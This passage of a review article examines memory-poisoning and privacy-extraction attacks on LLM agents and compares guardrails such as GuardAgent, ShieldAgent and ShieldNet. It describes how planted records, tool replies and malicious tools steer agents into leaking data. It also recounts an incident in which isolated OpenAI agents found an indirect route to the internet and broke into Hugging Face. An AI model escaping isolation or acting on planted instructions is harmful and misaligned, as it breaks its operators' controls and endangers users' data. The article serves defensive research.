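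The attack can also weaken as the memory fills with legitimate records. When the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the success rate of the MIMIC-III patient swap fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while the medication and shopping attacks stayed above 80%. The researchers suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from patient to patient, so the agent more easily retrieves a record about someone else. A busy hospital would have far more than 100 requests, and the researchers didn't test the attack at that scale.

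The researchers tried using GPT-4o to screen requests. With an instruction written for the hospital attacks, it caught 261 of 270 malicious requests in the hospital tests but none of the 225 in the shopping and multiple-choice tests. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 90% of the hospital attacks but only about 36% of the others. Under that general instruction, it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III requests, though only 3 of 50 in the other hospital dataset. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation, which seems too strong a conclusion from tests of one model and two instructions. It adds that guardrails such as GuardAgent are unlikely to stop MINJA, but the researchers didn't test any.

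### Attackers who never speak to the agent

An attacker might not need to be a user, because agents read web pages, emails and files, and some save what they find there. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) call AgentPoison's direct access a strong assumption and study an outsider who can only plant text where an agent will read it. Their paper shares no authors with Xiang's papers. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases for two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Most of these attacks have no trigger and plant a false fact, instruction or precedent meant to affect later work in general.

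The malicious content reached OpenClaw's memory in 34.3% of cases and Hermes's in 66.7%. Once there, it influenced a later session 17.4% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.7% on Hermes. Combining the two steps for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Since both agents used the same model, the gap must come from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. The attack most like Xiang's plants a fake record of a successful past task. OpenClaw saved the record in 31.7% of cases and followed it in 11.7% of those. The figures for Hermes were 73.3% and 35.5%.

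These figures support Xiang's general claim that attackers can exploit an agent's memory, and show that an outsider can sometimes do so without access to it. They don't test MINJA's version of the claim, because Dash and colleagues exclude memories shared by several users. The rates could also differ in practice, because much of the planted text reached the agent as a labelled block in the prompt instead of through a real email or web page.

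In tests of four filters built to catch planted instructions, the best one caught 84.4% of attacks that contained telltale signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. AgentPoison's driving records and MINJA's finished records would probably be in the second, harder-to-detect group.

The newest evidence suggests that a long, benign history protects an agent better than one might expect from AgentPoison. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) hid a single malicious instruction in the result of one tool call, then had GPT-5.6 Luna continue its tasks with five different memory systems. When all the tasks were of the same kind, a basic version of the instruction affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, and a version tuned to each memory system affected 9% to 46%.

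They then filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before running a mixed series of tasks. Four of the five systems still saved the instruction more than 95% of the time, but they retrieved it much less often, and it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But an attacker may need only one success, and in the worst system, 45% of the runs included at least one later task in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

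MINJA's decline on MIMIC-III fits this pattern. AgentPoison avoids the problem because its trigger moves requests away from the benign records, however many there are. However, it needs more access. None of these studies describes an attack that requires no special access and stays reliable in a large, busy memory.

### Reading other people's records

A shared memory can also leak the requests stored in it. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), by Bo Wang, Weiyi He and colleagues, with Xiang as fourth of seven authors, describes an attack called MEXTRA that works without planting anything in the memory. The attacker asks the agent to output the past requests it has just retrieved, in a form that suits its tools. A shopping agent, for instance, can type them into a search box. The attacker varies the wording so that each attempt retrieves different records.

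With 30 such prompts, the attacker recovered 50 of 200 stored requests from a hospital-records agent and 26 of 200 from a shopping agent, both running GPT-4o. The agents leaked nearly everything they retrieved, so the main limit on the attacker was how many different records the prompts could reach. Leaks were larger when the agent retrieved more records at a time and when it matched requests by spelling instead of meaning. A hospital request can itself reveal a patient's condition, so the attacker doesn't need the stored answer to do harm.

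Bo Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents stored all users' records together and that separating them by user would limit the attack. Separation would also block the basic form of MINJA, so it is the most obvious defense for agent memory. But it doesn't stop an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious tool's replies leave instructions in the agent's short-term memory, then steer the agent towards one private record after another. Even though each user had a separate memory, the attack extracted 47% of a user's records when the attacker could trigger it 20 times, and 80% when there was no limit.

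## Guardrails built for agents

The guardrails in Xiang's fourth claim are meant to check what an agent does with the records it can reach, which separate memories don't do.

Most guardrails for language models look for harmful text. LlamaGuard, for example, checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs for categories such as violent crime and child exploitation. In a summary for general readers, Xiang and colleagues write that traditional safeguards focus on "filtering text, not regulating actions". An agent can break a rule without producing any harmful text. A request to rent a car is harmless, and the agent's click on the booking button looks the same whether or not the customer has a driver's license. To judge the click, a guardrail needs information about the customer and the rule that applies.

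Developers could write the rules into the agent's own prompt, but they would have to repeat this for every new agent, and the extra instructions can interfere with the agent's work. When Xiang and colleagues tried this on a hospital-records agent running GPT-4, the agent correctly answered only 3.2% of the requests that the rules allowed.

### How GuardAgent checks an action

GuardAgent is a second agent that runs alongside the first. The developer gives it the safety rules in ordinary language and a description of the agent it protects. It then handles each request in five steps:

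1. It reads the user's request and the agent's log, which records the agent's reasoning and proposed action.
2. It retrieves similar cases from a memory of past checks. It measures similarity by counting the single-character edits that would turn one text into the other.
3. A language model uses these cases as demonstrations and writes a plan. The plan picks out the relevant rules, what they allow this user to do, and what the agent is trying to do.
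4. The model turns the plan into Python code, using functions that the developer has supplied.
5. GuardAgent runs the code, which allows or denies the action and gives the reason. If the code crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to fix it.

In one of the paper's cases, a nurse asks a question that requires both the medication and diagnosis databases. The rules let nurses open the medication database but not the diagnosis database. The code compares the two lists:

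{medication, diagnosis} − {databases open to nurses} = {diagnosis}

The diagnosis database is left over, so GuardAgent denies the request and gives that database as the reason. A language model with the same rules but no code wrongly added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permitted list and let the request through.

The model's mistake was a reasonable guess about how hospitals work, though Xiang and his co-authors describe the model as too "considerate". They had drawn up the permissions by asking ChatGPT, which suggested "limited access" to diagnoses for nurses, who may need them to care for patients. The researchers changed this to no access so that the benchmark would have enough requests to deny. The case shows that code can make a guardrail follow the written rule, even if a real hospital might not want that rule.

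### Results on hospital and web rules

The researchers built two benchmarks. The first has 316 hospital cases in which a physician, nurse or administrator asks a question. The guardrail should deny 162 of these questions. The second has 200 web tasks and six rules, such as no car rental without a license and no hotel booking for anyone under 18. Half of the tasks break a rule.

| Guardrail | Hospital accuracy | Web accuracy | Web violations missed, out of 100 |
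|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 50.3% | 51.0% | 98 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt, no code | 97.5% | 82.5% | 35 |
| GuardAgent with GPT-4 | 98.7% | 90.0% | 20 |
| Llama3.3-70B with a prompt, no code | 98.4% | 80.5% | 37 |
| GuardAgent with Llama3.3-70B | 99.1% | 93.0% | 6 |

LlamaGuard scored about 50% because it allowed almost everything, and about half the cases should have been allowed. It is designed to detect other kinds of harm, so the result confirms that it is unsuited to enforcing these rules but is little evidence of how well it detects those harms.

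With the four models tested, GuardAgent's accuracy ranged from 98.4% to 99.1% on the hospital cases and from 83.5% to 93.0% on the web tasks. On the web tasks, GuardAgent with GPT-4 never blocked a permitted task, but it let through one violation in five. It did worst on a rule about films, music and videos, because it failed to connect long, detailed requests with the rule. Running code can't catch a violation if GuardAgent's plan leaves out the relevant rule.

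Llama3.3-70B missed fewer violations, but the precision and recall figures imply that it also blocked about 8 of the 100 permitted web tasks, and that Llama3.1-70B blocked about 14. This contradicts the paper's claim that GuardAgent did not affect the agents' permitted work with any of the models.

The benefit of code also depends on the task. With Llama3.3-70B, the prompted model made only two more mistakes than GuardAgent on the 316 hospital cases. Code helped more with identifying the reasons for a denial. Prompted GPT-4 denied every forbidden hospital request but correctly identified all the forbidden data in only 67.9% of them, compared with 97.5% for GuardAgent. On the web tasks, GuardAgent was clearly more accurate with both models.

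The paper also states one of the web rules backwards, so that travelers must be *unvaccinated* to book a flight. GuardAgent still did well on flights, so if the researchers used the rule as printed, the language model must have corrected it while planning. The correction would have helped, but it would also have departed from the written rules, as the prompted model did in the nurse example.

### Would it stop a poisoned agent?

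Both benchmarks test whether a guardrail enforces rules on ordinary requests. They contain no triggers or poisoned records, so they don't measure resistance to BadChain or AgentPoison.

GuardAgent probably wouldn't stop BadChain, because multiplying an answer by 2.1 breaks no access rule. It probably wouldn't stop MINJA's patient swap either if the doctor is allowed to see both records. It is better suited to stopping AgentPoison's attempt to delete a patient's data, since a rule can forbid deletion. These are inferences from how the attacks work, and the GuardAgent paper doesn't test them.

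Chen, Kang and Li (2025) ran the one relevant test by other researchers. In *ShieldAgent*, they used AgentPoison to make a web agent break its rules, then tested several guardrails on recordings of safe and unsafe runs. GuardAgent classified 81.4% of the recordings correctly and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. So it can detect many of the effects of poisoning, though it identified only 55.9% of the broken rules.

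In that test, the poison was in the web agent's memory. GuardAgent also has a memory and imitates the examples it retrieves, so an attacker who could write to that memory might be able to corrupt the guardrail itself. This too is an inference from the design, which Xiang and his co-authors didn't test. They did show that GuardAgent relies on its examples to some extent. Without its memory and the supplied functions, its accuracy on the hospital cases fell from 98.7% to 90.8%.

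They also report that web accuracy fell from 90% to 84% when GuardAgent retrieved the least similar examples instead of the most similar. But their other figures imply an accuracy of 89.5%, since GuardAgent caught 79 violations instead of 80 and raised no false alarms. In any case, an irrelevant example is much less dangerous than a malicious one.

### ShieldAgent and tests on full tasks

Zhaorun Chen, who also worked on AgentPoison, led ShieldAgent. It is a rival to GuardAgent, although Bo Li worked on both guardrails. Chen and colleagues criticize GuardAgent for relying on the model's own knowledge instead of enforcing explicit policies. This is partly unfair, since GuardAgent does receive explicit rules and turns them into code. A fairer criticism is that GuardAgent has to reinterpret the rules for every request.

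ShieldAgent does more of this work in advance. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and rewrites them in formal logic, as statements about facts that are either true or false. The system groups the rules by action, so that it only has to check the relevant ones, and learns a weight for each rule from labeled examples. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses tools to establish the facts and then calculates:

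P(w) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ θᵣ · 1[w obeys r])

Here w is the situation, θᵣ is the weight of rule r, and the bracketed term is 1 if the situation obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z scales the results so that they are probabilities. ShieldAgent works out P with the action and without it, and allows the action if

P(with action) − P(without action) ≥ ε

The developer sets the threshold ε. Weighting the rules is meant to reduce false alarms from badly extracted rules, but it also means no rule is absolute.

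On the AgentPoison recordings, ShieldAgent was right 90.4% of the time, with false alarms on 5.6% of safe runs. It took about 31 seconds per recording, half as long as GuardAgent took. It was less impressive at guiding a working agent. With ShieldAgent, 50.7% of the tasks that the web agent completed on GitLab, a site for sharing code, followed the policies, compared with 36.1% with GuardAgent and 22.8% with no guardrail.

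*OSGuard* (2026) points to a similar problem with agents that operate a computer. The best guardrail judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly but did substantially worse on actions from full tasks with added hazards.

Checks on individual actions can still be useful. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the test. The best agent handled 74.8% of the scenarios correctly. The researchers then added checks before each tool call for wrong arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. On one platform, the checks fixed 30 of Claude Opus 4.5's 151 failures and spoiled 2 of its 429 successes. Adding safety instructions to the prompt improved the same model's score by 0.4 points.

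These results are better evidence about reliability than about security, because more than two-thirds of the scenarios involved no attack or malfunction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results, which may have favored the checks. Naik and his co-authors note that few benchmarks compare guardrails on the same tasks, but they didn't include GuardAgent or ShieldAgent in their own tests.

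### Malicious users and malicious tools

Xiang's later work with other researchers covers dangers that GuardAgent's benchmarks leave out. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Harness is Not Secure*, introduced AdvCLI, a set of 140 malicious tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. Xiang is eleventh of twelve authors. The researchers ran the agents on a small simulated company network and used fixed programs, instead of a language model, to check whether each attack had worked. The averages across 14 combinations of agent and model were:

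| Type of task | Number of tasks | Agent started work | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain malicious request | 40 | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Request that names a technique | 74 | 71.5% | 46.1% |
| Attack with several stages | 26 | 40.1% | 18.7% |

The success rate depended on the software around the model. With Claude Opus 4.1, requests that named a technique succeeded 62.2% of the time in Cursor's command-line agent but 39.2% in its code editor. In Claude Code with the newer Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 21.6%.

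AdvCLI complicates the argument against text filters. Llama Guard 4, a newer version of LlamaGuard, let through only 28.75% of the requests that named a technique, while OpenAI's moderation filter let through 83.75%. These percentages fit a set of 80 requests better than the current 74, so they may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. Luo and colleagues are right that input filters are insufficient, but blocking about 70% of malicious requests is still useful. Harm is easier for a filter to detect here than in the nurse's case because the request itself describes something harmful. The researchers didn't test any guardrails built for agents.

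A compromised tool is harder to catch, because the request, the agent's log and the tool's answer can all look normal. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clock tool that correctly reports the time in Kolkata while secretly collecting settings from another device on the network. A guardrail that reads only the log, as GuardAgent does, would miss this attack. Xiang, listed under the University of Georgia, is third of *ShieldNet*'s eight authors.

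ShieldNet examines the tool's network traffic instead. It decrypts the traffic, turns it into a list of events, and passes the list to a small language model trained to recognize attacks. The researchers tested it on real tools into which they had inserted malicious code. For individual traffic records, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.995 out of 1, with false alarms on 0.8% of harmless records. When they judged each tool as a whole, the F1 score was 0.998 and the false alarm rate was 2.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 0.027 when given only each tool's inputs and outputs.

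The F-1 scores make the task look easier than it is. A detector that flagged every tool as malicious still scored 0.974, which implies that about 95% of the test cases were malicious. In normal use, nearly all tools are harmless, so false alarms matter more. If one tool in 1,000 were malicious, a false-alarm rate of 2.2% would produce about 22 false alarms for each malicious tool.

The test may also be flawed. To confirm that each attack had run, the researchers made the malicious code send a harmless signal, such as a ping. A traffic sample in the paper still contains pings, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize the signal. This could help explain why it also did well on three types of attack it hadn't seen in training. Yuan and his co-authors acknowledge that ShieldNet can't detect actions that stay on one machine, such as deleting a file.

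### Should a model do the guarding?

Researchers from Google, NVIDIA, universities and other organizations make a more basic objection in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They want developers to treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The agent should have only the permissions it needs, and a separate mechanism should check every action against an explicit policy. They argue that another LLM is unsatisfactory as that mechanism because nobody can specify exactly what it will allow or prove that it will be consistent. An attacker may also find inputs that fool both the agent and the guardrail.

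GuardAgent's hospital benchmark supports their case, although they don't discuss it. Its rules are a table of roles and database columns, and ordinary database permissions can enforce them exactly, without a language model. The web rules are a better argument for GuardAgent, because enforcing them can mean deciding whether a long request about an evening's entertainment falls under a rule about films. GuardAgent also made most of its mistakes on the web rules.

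The systems researchers admit they haven't solved this problem. People instruct agents in everyday language, and the meaning of a word like "sensitive" depends on context. Current methods for translating these instructions into a formal policy usually rely on an LLM whose output nobody checks. The researchers also accept that models and fixed controls can work together, and cite GuardAgent and ShieldAgent as examples that combine a model's reasoning with executable checks. The disagreement is therefore narrower than their title suggests. They object to relying on a model-written check unless something independent verifies it, and GuardAgent writes a new check for every request.

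Their evidence comes from eleven real attacks. In one, a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. Tighter limits on what could write to the memory and which servers the app could contact would probably have prevented this. But the researchers worked this out afterwards and didn't build or test the defenses.

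Conventional controls can fail too. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared service for downloading software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The systems researchers reply that the controls were incomplete because they blocked direct connections but left an indirect route open. Their reading is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every route before a capable agent does.

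Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, propose a stricter version of the systems approach. The agent must express each action as logical constraints, which a solver checks against fixed safety rules before the agent can act. The guardrail blocked every attack in two simulated scenarios, money transfers and data theft, with no false alarms. Its security guarantee holds only if the constraints describe the action accurately and the rules cover the danger. Two scenarios are too few to show how often both conditions would be met in practice.
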